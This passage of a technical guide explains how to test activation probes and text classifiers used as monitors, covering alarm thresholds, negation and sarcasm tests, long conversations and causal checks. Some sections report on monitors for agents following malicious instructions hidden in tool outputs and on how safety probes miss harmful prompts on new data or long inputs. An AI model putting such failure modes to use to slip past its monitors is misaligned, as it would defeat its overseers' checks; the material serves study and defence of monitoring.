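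Some of those false alarms occur because the datasets count different things as harmful. The effect of rarity would remain even if everyone agreed on the labels.

An operator can tolerate low precision if each alarm is easy to handle, for example if it only triggers a second automatic check. If an alarm interrupts the customer or sends the conversation to a person, 11 false alarms for every correct one will probably be too many.

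### From a good AUROC to a usable alarm

AUROC is a poor guide to how a monitor behaves at one strict threshold. Suppose 92 of 100 calm customers score lower than every angry customer, but the other eight score higher than all the angry customers, perhaps because they type in capital letters. The AUROC is 0.92. If the shop can accept false alarms for at most five of the 100 calm customers, the threshold has to be above the scores of at least three of those eight. That puts it above every angry customer's score too, so the monitor misses all the angry customers.

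*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports a similar real case. A probe predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, using activations averaged over the agent's whole input. It had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs. The alarm test grouped ten attempts at each task into one case. With a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful run.

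The monitors did better in two other tests in the paper, one using McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data and the other predicting whether a model would refuse a request. In each test, the paper fixed the threshold on one dataset and measured the results on another. The table compares monitors that used only text with monitors that used only activations. For the hidden instructions, the table shows the paper's main probe, which read the last token.

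| Target | Monitor | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | False positives, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | False positives, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversation | Text | 0.940 | 38% | 0.3% | 67% | 5.0% |
| High-stakes conversation | Activations | 0.945 | 50% | 1.0% | 65% | 2.0% |
| Refusal | Text | 0.899 | 61% | 4.7% | 74% | 11.8% |
| Refusal | Activations | 0.934 | 72% | 1.8% | 78% | 8.7% |
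| Hidden instruction | Text | 0.786 | 5% | 2.7% | 58% | 20.0% |
| Hidden instruction | Activations | 0.803 | 5% | 0.0% | 53% | 18.7% |

For high-stakes conversations, the two monitors had almost the same AUROC. The probe caught more cases under the 5% limit and slightly fewer under the 10% limit, though both differences could be due to chance. For refusals, the probe had a clearer advantage. Combining text and activations raised the AUROC for high-stakes conversations to 0.957, but the combined monitor caught 64% of cases under the 5% limit and 74% under the 10% limit. No monitor reached the paper's target of 80% under both limits, though some operators would accept less.

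#### Setting the threshold

In the high-stakes test, the actual false positive rates were far below the limits, so the thresholds were stricter than necessary. This happened because there were only 69 low-stakes examples for setting them. With so few examples, a threshold has to be very strict to ensure with confidence that the false positive rate stays within the limit.

To see why, suppose the shop scores m harmless conversations and sets the threshold at the highest score. The true false positive rate can exceed a limit α only if none of the m conversations came from the top-scoring share α of all harmless conversations. The probability of that is (1 − α)^m. To keep it at or below 5%, the shop needs

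m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

| Limit on false positives | Harmless conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum numbers, and the conversations have to be independent, so ten from the same customer don't count as ten. With more conversations, the shop can choose a threshold below the highest score and catch more real cases. Another of the paper's tests, on a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent negative examples, which was too few for either limit, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Its false positive rate was zero, but the paper rightly does not count this as a success.

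The calculation also depends on future conversations resembling those used to set the threshold. In the test with hidden instructions, thresholds meant to allow 10% false positives produced 18.7% and 20.0%. For the probe, a gap that large would occur about 0.2% of the time if the two sets of cases were alike. An operator should measure the false positive rate again on recent conversations instead of relying on the original limit.

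A monitor can also have a low false positive rate overall but a high one in a particular group. Under the 5% limit, the text monitor's only two false alarms for hidden instructions both came from tasks that used the messaging app Slack. Its false positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall. These are very small numbers, but the shop could also calculate the rate separately for each language or type of complaint.

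#### Counting alarms by conversation

The limit has to apply to whatever takes up the operator's time or money, which for the shop is usually a whole conversation. False alarms on single messages add up over a conversation, and how quickly depends on whether the errors are independent. They rarely are, since a customer who writes in capital letters may trigger the monitor every time. If the false positive rate is 5% per message, the shop knows only that the rate for a ten-message conversation is between 5% and 50%. It can avoid this problem by using the highest score from each harmless conversation to set the threshold.

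#### Choosing between probes

Choosing a probe by AUROC can also lead an operator to pick the wrong one. In an exploratory test on refusals, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* trained a probe to do well at false positive rates of up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but under the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A probe trained similarly for a 5% limit caught 57% instead of 72%, so this kind of training does not reliably improve detection.

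Meyoyan and Del Corro trained versions of their self-attention probe on the sentiment dataset SST-2, changing only how much each version compressed the activations. The average AUROC was between 0.990 and 0.992 for every version, but average accuracy ranged from 89.88% to 95.44%. The versions ranked the reviews almost equally well, so the less accurate ones probably had badly placed cut-offs. Choosing a new cut-off on validation data might have recovered most of the lost accuracy without retraining the probe.

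## Testing with negation, rewording and new kinds of text

A monitor can score well on held-out messages and still fail nearly every time on one kind of wording, if few of the messages use it. A separate test set, with each item targeting one kind of wording, exposes the problem. The operator sets the thresholds of both monitors before testing them on the same items.

### Building the test set

Most items are minimal pairs, two messages that differ as little as possible. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea from software testing in a method called CheckList, which has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known labels, often generated from a template. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the label, such as a typo or a different city. A directional test makes a change that should move the score one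 way or not at all. For example, adding "You are lame" to a complaint should not make its score more positive. Invariance and directional tests compare a monitor's outputs with each other, so they also work on unlabelled messages.

Contrast sets and counterfactually revised reviews, which date from about the same time, use human editors instead of templates. An editor changes a real text just enough to reverse its correct label. This takes more work, but the edited texts read more like real messages.

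For the shop, the test set might include these invented items:

| What the item tests | Example | Correct result | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key word | "The courier was careful" / "The courier was careless" | Positive, then negative | Both get the same label |
| Negation | "I'm happy with the refund" / "I'm not happy with the refund" | Positive, then negative | "Happy" makes both positive |
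| Sarcasm | "Fantastic, another week without my refund" | Negative | "Fantastic" makes it positive |
| Implied emotion | "The cake stand came the day after her wedding" | Negative | The score is close to neutral |
| Paraphrase | "My parcel still hasn't come" / "I have yet to receive my parcel" | Same label | The polite version passes as neutral |
| Another language | "My money still isn't here" / "Mein Geld ist immer noch nicht da" | Same label | The monitor flags only the English |
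| Long conversation | An angry message alone / the same message after 40 calm ones | Flag both | The monitor flags only the short version |
| New domain | A late delivery / a hacked account | Negative for both | The monitor misses the account complaint |

Each test also needs items that the monitor should not flag. For example, a sincere "Fantastic, my refund came in a day" tests whether the monitor has learned to treat "fantastic" as sarcastic.

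Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, write the rule for a pair as

P(f(x)) = g(P(x))

where x is the original message, f is the edit, P is the monitor and g is the expected change in its output. In an invariance test, g changes nothing. The pass rate is the share of tests in which the equation holds.

When the two messages in a pair have different correct labels, the pair should pass only if the monitor labels both correctly. A monitor that ignores the word "not" gives both messages in a negation pair the same label, so it gets half of the messages right but none of the pairs.

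The expected answers also need to be checked. Racharak and colleagues illustrate negation by changing "common" to "not uncommon" in a question about penguins in Miami. Under their formula, the answer should reverse, but the two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a model that answers correctly would fail the test.

The number of test items also matters. Racharak and colleagues used 50 chat messages in their sentiment tests. A monitor that passes 50 out of 50 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of almost 6%, by the same calculation that gave the minimum numbers for setting thresholds. If the shop later trains on the items its monitor failed, it will need new ones for the next test.

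### Negation

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment services in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2 film reviews. The table shows the percentage of items each system failed on three kinds of negation, with an example of each kind.

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
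| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

BERT and RoBERTa differed by about two points in accuracy on ordinary SST-2 reviews (92.7% and 94.8%), but their failure rates differed by 78 points when the negation came at the end of the sentence. The services also failed 37% to 42% of items in which the sentiment changed over time, such as "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." The same problem arises in support monitoring when a customer whose fault has been fixed describes how angry they were the day before.

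These systems are old, and current language models are much better at following a sentence, but negation still causes errors. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested were nearly perfect on positive prompts and significantly worse on negated ones. A separate measure showed that the models responded to negation internally even when their final answer was wrong. A probe on a middle layer might therefore detect a negation that the same model misses when prompted for a label, although the study did not test this on sentiment.

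The form of the negation also matters. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy on logic questions differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not", so the shop should test "dissatisfied" as well as "not satisfied". If a text classifier fails these tests, more training may help. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports large improvements on negation benchmarks after fine-tuning text models on examples of negation and hedging written by a language model.

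#### How negation changes a probe's score

A probe's result depends on the layer. Tigges and colleagues studied 27 examples in GPT2-small, including "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". The words "fail" and "doubt" score negative in the first couple of layers and positive a few layers later. All 27 examples flipped between layers 1 and 10 when the researchers fitted the sentiment direction with logistic regression, compared with 26 for DAS or K-means, 24 for mean difference and 21 for PCA.

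The flips were often partial. Their median size, measured around the mean activation, was 107% for DAS and 86% for logistic regression, but only about 45% for mean difference and PCA. With those two methods, a negated word may end up near the cut-off. The sample is small and the model is tiny by current standards, but the result is another reason not to read sentiment from the first layers.

Sofroniew and colleagues compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. In early layers, the matching vector had a similar positive score at the emotion word in both cases. By the late layers, the score at that word was still high for "feeling" but had dropped to near zero for "not feeling". At the colon before the reply, the two cases differed only in later layers.

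If the score on a "happy" vector drops to near zero on "I'm not happy", the operator can't tell the complaint from a neutral message about an order number from that score alone. To catch the complaint, the operator also needs a polarity direction or the vectors for unpleasant emotions.

Sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" cause a different problem, because the activations at "awful" can't reflect the later "wasn't" at any layer. A probe that averages over all tokens will include the misleading score from "awful", and one that takes the most negative token may use only that score. A probe applied at the end of the message is safer.

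### Sarcasm and paraphrase

Sarcasm is hard to detect because the evidence may be in the events described rather than in any particular word. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which looks for a sarcasm signal in activations, gives the example of a tweet that begins "there's no better way to wake up". The writer then describes one dog landing on their stomach while another leaves a dead rodent on the bed.

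In Shroff's (2026) *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, a RoBERTa classifier trained on Twitter sentiment was only slightly less confident about sarcastic tweets than about others. Across 3,468 tweets, a quarter of them sarcastic, its confidence averaged 0.741 on the sarcastic ones and 0.770 on the rest. The difference is statistically clear but too small to be useful. Shroff's test statistic implies that a random sarcastic tweet gets a lower confidence than a random non-sarcastic one only about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The tweets have no sentiment labels, so the study cannot measure how often the classifier was wrong.

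Confidence predicted accuracy much better on ordinary Yelp reviews. The classifier was 41.3% accurate on the 14% of reviews where its confidence was below 0.6, and 88.9% accurate on the rest. Shroff chose the 0.6 threshold using the same reviews, so the gap may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

Models that have not been trained to detect sarcasm also struggle with it. In *SarcasmReasoner* (2026), the best model without such training was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Its class-averaged F1 scores on two datasets were 63.13% and 64.53%, while conventional classifiers trained for the task reached 70.14% and 73.68%. After additional training on the task, a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the larger one. The datasets combine text with other media, and today's leading models are far stronger than those tested, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current text classifier would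 perform. But the gain from training suggests that the shop should collect sarcastic messages from its own customers.

#### Rewriting by language models

Shroff also had two small language models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma4-E4B, paraphrase 5,000 Yelp reviews without changing their sentiment. The RoBERTa classifier was 82.2% accurate on the originals, 88.0% on Qwen's versions and 86.0% on Gemma's. Shroff suggests that the rewriting removed quirks of style that confuse a classifier trained on tweets. The models may also have made the sentiment more explicit, which would make the paraphrases easier to classify.

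Accuracy rose even though the classifier often failed the invariance test. It labeled 573 of Qwen's paraphrases, about one in nine, differently from the original texts. Shroff counts 291 of these changes as improvements and 282 as losses, which would raise accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, not the reported 5.8. A rise of 5.8 points would require about 290 more improvements than losses.

The shop should therefore report both the accuracy on reworded messages and the share of labels that changed. It should also have people write some of the paraphrases, because a test made entirely of AI rewrites could make a text classifier look more robust than it is. However, complaints that customers polish with AI may be easier to monitor.

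### Emotion without emotion words

A probe that responds to "I am furious" may have detected anger or just the word "furious". Sofroniew and colleagues checked their emotion vectors on the 12 messages that Hollowell later reused, each of which suggests an emotion without naming it. The message for "sad", for example, is about the death of a dog after fourteen years. The vectors' activations at the colon before the reply generally matched the intended emotions. However, some messages contain other emotional language, such as "I feel terrible" in the one for "guilty" and "I want to scream" in the one for "angry".

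This problem is less likely to affect their tests with numbers, such as the Tylenol test. In that test, the "terrified" scores still differed clearly at the colon before the reply. The scores at the colon also changed with the dose in a plainer message, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". No emotion word differs between the versions, so the model must have combined the number with its context.

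The shop could copy this design with "I've been waiting 2 days" and "I've been waiting 60 days". It should also include a pair where the larger number is good news, such as credits of $2 and $60. A monitor that has only learned to associate large numbers with trouble would pass the first test but fail the second.

#### Matched stories

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested probes on 96 short stories, each conveying one of eight emotions through events alone, and 96 neutral counterparts. The probes used activations from six Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their AUROC was at least 0.999 for separating emotional stories from neutral ones and 0.93 to 0.99 for telling the eight emotions apart. On texts containing emotion words, the AUROC for telling the emotions apart was at least 0.999.

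Probes trained on texts with emotion words and tested on the stories without them had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.94, with the lowest score for the smallest model. This is the most relevant result for an operator. The shop's training data will probably be full of words like "angry" and "disappointed", so its probe may be less accurate on customers who only describe what happened. Probes trained on the stories and tested on the texts with emotion words did better, at 0.92 to 0.96, which is a reason to include messages without emotion words in the training data.

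Keeman concludes that the probes detected more than keywords. The evidence rules out simple reliance on emotion words, and 24 vivid but unemotional texts received an average emotion probability of only 0.04. But the probes may still have relied on other vocabulary. Stories about betrayal and illness contain words such as "death" that their neutral counterparts lack, and the probes scored highest in early layers, where vocabulary matters most. Keeman compared the probes with lists of emotion words, but a classifier trained on the stories' own words would be a stronger baseline. The prompts also asked the model to name the emotion, which may make the emotion easier to read from the activations than it would be in an ordinary support conversation.

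*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) extends the set to 480 texts: 192 emotional stories, a neutral counterpart for each, 48 milder stories and 48 vivid texts without emotion. In one story, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by four percent and the brother co-signed the original account.

The paper tests text classifiers on the set, but no probes. VADER, a sentiment tool based on a word list, gave slightly positive median scores to the stories about rage and grief and negative scores to those about amazement and admiration. A small language model fine-tuned to recognise emotions in Reddit comments gave the emotional stories an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, compared with 0.24 for the neutral versions. But it identified the right emotion for only 5.2% of the emotional stories,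 compared with 82.5% for texts that contain emotion words. For most of the eight emotions, it assigned much of the probability to disgust.

These results do not show that probes are better than text classifiers at detecting implied emotion. The probes were trained on the stories, while Keeman used the text classifiers without further training, and the two papers report different measures. A current language model would also be a much stronger baseline than either classifier. The set is mainly useful to the shop as a template for writing its own pairs, because all the stories are in English, in the third person and written by one psychologist.

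### New datasets

A monitor that passes tests on small changes in wording can still fail on text from a new source. The clearest evidence comes from probes for harmful requests, not sentiment. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets, but the probes detected only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two other harmful datasets.

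The probes had learned how the harmful requests were phrased. When the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the resulting harmless requests. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests so that they no longer followed the original pattern, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them correctly.

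This was partly a result of the training data. The two datasets differ in style, so a probe can separate them without detecting harm. A classifier based on short word sequences did nearly as well as the probe on the original data, usually with an accuracy above 95%, which suggested that the test could not distinguish detecting harm from recognising vocabulary.

#### Probes against word-based classifiers

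*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested probes on XSTest, a dataset that pairs safe and unsafe prompts containing the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Those words alone therefore don't show which prompts are unsafe. Each probe was tested on kinds of prompt it had not seen in training. Across four models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text classifier, which used short sequences of characters.

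The probes' lead was smaller on OR-Bench, an independent set of prompts not used to train them. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84 across models, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. A sentiment probe could make the same kind of mistake by flagging the calm order for a book about bereavement.

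Thresholds did not transfer between datasets either. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. An operator who moves a monitor to a new kind of text should check the threshold before deciding that the probe has failed.

Both results compare probes with a simple text classifier trained on only 450 prompts, so they do not show that a probe would beat a capable language model. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted which physics questions would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. It beat a TF-IDF classifier by 0.11 AUROC, but it beat a measure of the model's uncertainty by only 0.03, well within the margin of error. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, a TF-IDF classifier alone reached an AUROC of 0.97 on one model's factual answers, which left little room for a probe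 to do better.

#### Probe design

A probe's design also affects how much accuracy it loses on new data. Meyoyan and Del Corro trained three probes on prompts from either ToxicChat or a different dataset, WildGuardMix, then tested them on held-out toxic prompts from ToxicChat.

| Probe | F1, trained on ToxicChat | F1, trained on WildGuardMix | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pooling | 73.53% | 53.33% | 20.2 |
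| Scoring attention | 80.49% | 64.81% | 15.7 |
| Multi-head self-attention | 84.51% | 72.88% | 11.6 |

The probe with the most parameters lost the least performance, although large probes can more easily memorise their training data. The pooling probe became worse at ranking toxic prompts above harmless ones, and the area under its precision–recall curve fell from 0.812 to 0.565. This area doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a badly placed cut-off cannot explain all of the pooling probe's loss.

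Text classifiers, like activation probes, can perform poorly when the data changes. On ToxicChat, the guard model WildGuard had an F1 of 70.8%, and Llama Guard 2 had only 47.1%.

#### Other languages

There is less evidence about sentiment in other languages. Tigges and colleagues fitted a direction on English adjectives and applied it to the opening of *Harry Potter* in French. The most extreme scores looked sensible, but this was a visual check of one passage and did not measure accuracy. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, models transferred poorly even between varieties of English, such as from British to Indian English, especially for sarcasm. The shop should ask fluent speakers to write or check its test messages, because a literal translation can lose the tone that a message is meant to test.

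### Long conversations

A long conversation can hide a short outburst from a probe that averages over tokens. Suppose an angry passage of 20 tokens scores 5 per token and every other token scores −1. In a message of 100 tokens, the average is

(20 × 5 − 80 × 1) / 100 = 0.2

which is above a cut-off of 0. In a conversation of 2,000 tokens, it is

(20 × 5 − 1,980 × 1) / 2,000 = −0.94

and the probe misses the anger, although the customer's words are the same.

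Kramár and colleagues measured this effect using requests for help with cyberattacks. They created long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Except for one attention probe, the probes in the table were trained only on shorter prompts.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
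|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Highest average over 10-token windows, with attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |

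Attention alone did not solve the problem because an attention probe takes a weighted average, so a very large number of harmless tokens with small weights can together outweigh the important ones. Training on long prompts reduced the miss rate from 87.88% to 1.34% but required 22 times the resources.

MultiMax takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores, so harmless text cannot dilute the signal. But each extra token adds a chance of a false alarm, and the probe flagged 7.76% of the harmless long prompts. Averaging scores over short windows and taking the highest average was a better compromise. This is similar to averaging scores over each sentence, which would protect the shop from stray high scores on single tokens.

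Text classifiers can fail on long prompts too, as Flash Lite did. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6.06% of long attacks.

Support conversations are much shorter than these prompts, so the shop should expect a smaller effect. The test on conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns may be a closer parallel, because customers can also become angry gradually, with no single message that stands out. The linear probe missed 63.32% of these conversations, the window-based probe missed 26.25% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51%. The shop can test for both problems by placing the same outburst at the start, middle and end of calm conversations, and by writing others in which the customer slowly loses patience.

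Tests like these cover wording that customers use naturally, but someone who deliberately optimises text against either kind of monitor can defeat it. No published study appears to compare a probe with a text classifier on sentiment phrased to mislead them, so it is unknown which would classify such text more accurately.

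## Testing whether the model uses the signal

A sentiment probe can pass every test of wording and still detect a signal that has no effect on the model's output. In the refund example, the assistant's activations may reflect the customer's anger while something else causes the $50 credit, such as a tendency to compensate for any late delivery. This matters to an operator who wants to know what led to the credit, but not to one who only counts angry customers.

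### How information can go unused

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a positive message and −1 for a negative one, and the second is 1 if the customer mentions a refund and 0 otherwise. If the later layers use only the second number to choose a reply, a sentiment probe on the first number will be 100% accurate, but setting that number to zero will never change the reply.

Real models can represent sentiment without using it because they learn to predict many kinds of text. Sentiment helps predict the next word of a film review but rarely helps predict an order number, and the model may compute it in both cases. Information can also remain in later layers after an earlier layer has used it.

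### Control tasks

A probe's accuracy may also come from the probe's own learning ability. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that label each word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, using activations from an older language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

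selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0, and a small neural network scored 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network was so good at memorising that its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity can also affect which layer to choose. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer. The emotion probes that did best in the earliest Llama layers may have done so for the same reason.

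Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls but object to the control task. It always gives "love" the same label, whereas in real sentences the word can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, unlike in the real task. The control still measures memorisation, but a probe can take other shortcuts.

Sentiment labels usually apply to whole messages, so sentiment probes need a different control. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for four concepts, including ambition and envy. As controls, they retrained the probes with shuffled labels or scrambled input text and tested them on the original examples. They also compressed the activations and found that probes with fewer than 80 parameters still had good accuracy. Shuffling the labels is a fairly weak control for messages, because almost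 any probe trained on random labels will score near 50% on new messages. It mainly catches mistakes such as test messages leaking into the training data.

A control aimed at a specific shortcut is more useful. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes of reasoning models were detecting only how far along a chain of reasoning each activation came from. One control gave all activations at the same position one random label, which a probe could learn only by recognising the position. A second control shuffled the real labels within each position. The original probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. The shop could likewise give each product a random label to see how well its probe can recognise the product a customer is complaining about.

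*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. Even so, the model may not use that information.

### Removing information

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, a model that predicts words from the surrounding text, uses particular properties of that text. They removed information about each property from BERT's activations and checked whether its predictions got worse. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to detect it, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until no probe did better than guessing the most common label.

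Removing anything from an activation can do damage, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows percentages.

| Information removed | Accuracy of a probe for it | Words predicted correctly before | After removing random directions | After removing the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where phrases start | 85.12 | 94.00 | 93.75 | 94.21 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.53 | 94.00 | 92.56 | 83.14 |
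| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.34 | 94.12 | 89.65 | 61.92 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.50 | 94.12 | 56.47 | 12.31 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, but BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered its accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions, so BERT relies on that information. The last row is harder to interpret because INLP removed 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random also ruined many predictions.

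Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much the model needed the information (a rank correlation of about 0.09). Six properties is a small sample, but the phrase result alone shows that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the information.

The result applies only to one layer and one task. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words that BERT had to predict, removing the same information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 0.3.

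#### When removal damages something else

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) found that this kind of test can also indicate that a model uses a signal when it doesn't. This can happen when other features correlate with the concept in the training data. Even if a probe could reach 100% accuracy using only the concept, it will often give some weight to those features because doing so separates the two groups by a wider margin.

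Suppose the first number in an activation tells the model whether a customer wants a refund, with positive meaning yes, and the second measures how negative the message is. The model decides whether to process a refund from the first number alone. In the training messages, refund requests tend to be negative, so a probe for negativity learns the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). A clearly negative refund request has the activation (1, 2), which scores

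0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

Removing the probe's direction leaves

(1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

The first number is now negative, so the model no longer processes the refund. The operator would wrongly conclude that the model had used the customer's negativity.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this with text classifiers they had trained to ignore a concept, including a tweet sentiment classifier trained to ignore the author's race. INLP should not have affected these classifiers, but when the concept and the task were correlated in the data used for removal, it reduced accuracy to below 60% on both Twitter datasets and to chance on a dataset about whether sentences contradict each other. Removing random directions as a control is a poor safeguard here, because they rarely overlap much with the features the task depends on.

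More precise methods help to some extent. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares INLP with two newer methods that remove less unrelated information. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more damage than INLP, which makes an INLP result hard to interpret. This did not happen with mean projection or LEACE. But if negative messages in the data are mostly refund requests, any method that learns from those messages may remove information about both sentiment and refund requests. Matched texts address that problem directly, and Kumar and colleagues also recommend edited pairs in which only the concept changes.

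### Patching, ablation and steering along one direction

A sentiment monitor usually reads a single direction, so researchers can test it with smaller interventions. In the formulas below, h is the activation, h′ is the edited activation, and d is the sentiment direction, scaled to length 1.

**Directional patching**, which DAS also uses during training, replaces the sentiment activation with its value from another prompt, whose activation is g:

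h′ = h + ((g − h) · d) d

**Directional ablation** sets it to zero, or in some versions to an average value:

h′ = h − (h · d) d

**Steering** pushes the activation along the direction with a strength a. In one common version, the push is a multiple of the activation's own length, written ‖h‖:

h′ = h + a ‖h‖ d

For example, let h = (3, 4), which has length 5, d = (1, 0), and the other prompt's activation g = (−2, 7). Patching gives (−2, 4), ablation gives (0, 4), and steering with a = −0.1 gives (2.5, 4). In each case, the model continues from the edited activation, and the researchers compare its output with the original output.

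Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on the direction. Steering tests whether shifting activations along it is enough to change the output, so a positive result doesn't show that the model ordinarily relies on the direction. Patching falls between the two because it inserts a value that the model computed for a real text.

#### Controls for each intervention

All three interventions need a comparison with random directions. For patching, replacing the whole activation gives the largest effect to expect at that point in the model. Ablation also needs a test on another task that should not depend on sentiment, to check that the model still works.

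Steering needs the most care, because a hard enough push in any direction will change the output. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions at an equal side effect by adjusting the strength of each push until they all changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses random directions and directions perpendicular to the learned one as controls in a study of correct answers. In Qwen2-7B, steering from one extreme to the other along the learned direction changed accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and none of the controls had a statistically significant effect.

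People or models judging steered text should not know which version is which. In *Don't Ask* (2026), a judge model compared pairs of responses steered in opposite directions. It picked the intended one 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and concept; guessing would give 50%. Stronger steering made the difference easier to detect in 30 of 32 combinations of model and concept.

A steering test that finds no effect also needs checking, because it may have been unable to detect one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that perfectly distinguished true statements from false ones, although small pushes along its direction had no effect in two of the settings tested. In one of them, the model gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials, however strong the push. But it had given none before steering either, so the test could only have detected an increase. To test whether suppressing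 anger reduces goodwill credits, the shop would need conversations in which the assistant sometimes gives them without steering.

### Patching sentiment in film reviews

Tigges and colleagues patched their sentiment directions in Pythia-1.4b. They fitted the directions on the earlier film template, then tested them on the template and on natural reviews. For the natural reviews, they made 460 pairs of phrases of equal token length, using only phrases the model had classified correctly. They swapped the sentiment activation in one layer and counted how often the model's answer changed between "Positive" and "Negative". The table shows the best layer for each method.

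| Direction | Answers flipped, template | Answers flipped, natural reviews | Average shift in the logit difference, natural reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0% | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% | 30.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% | 27.5% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% | 17.8% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

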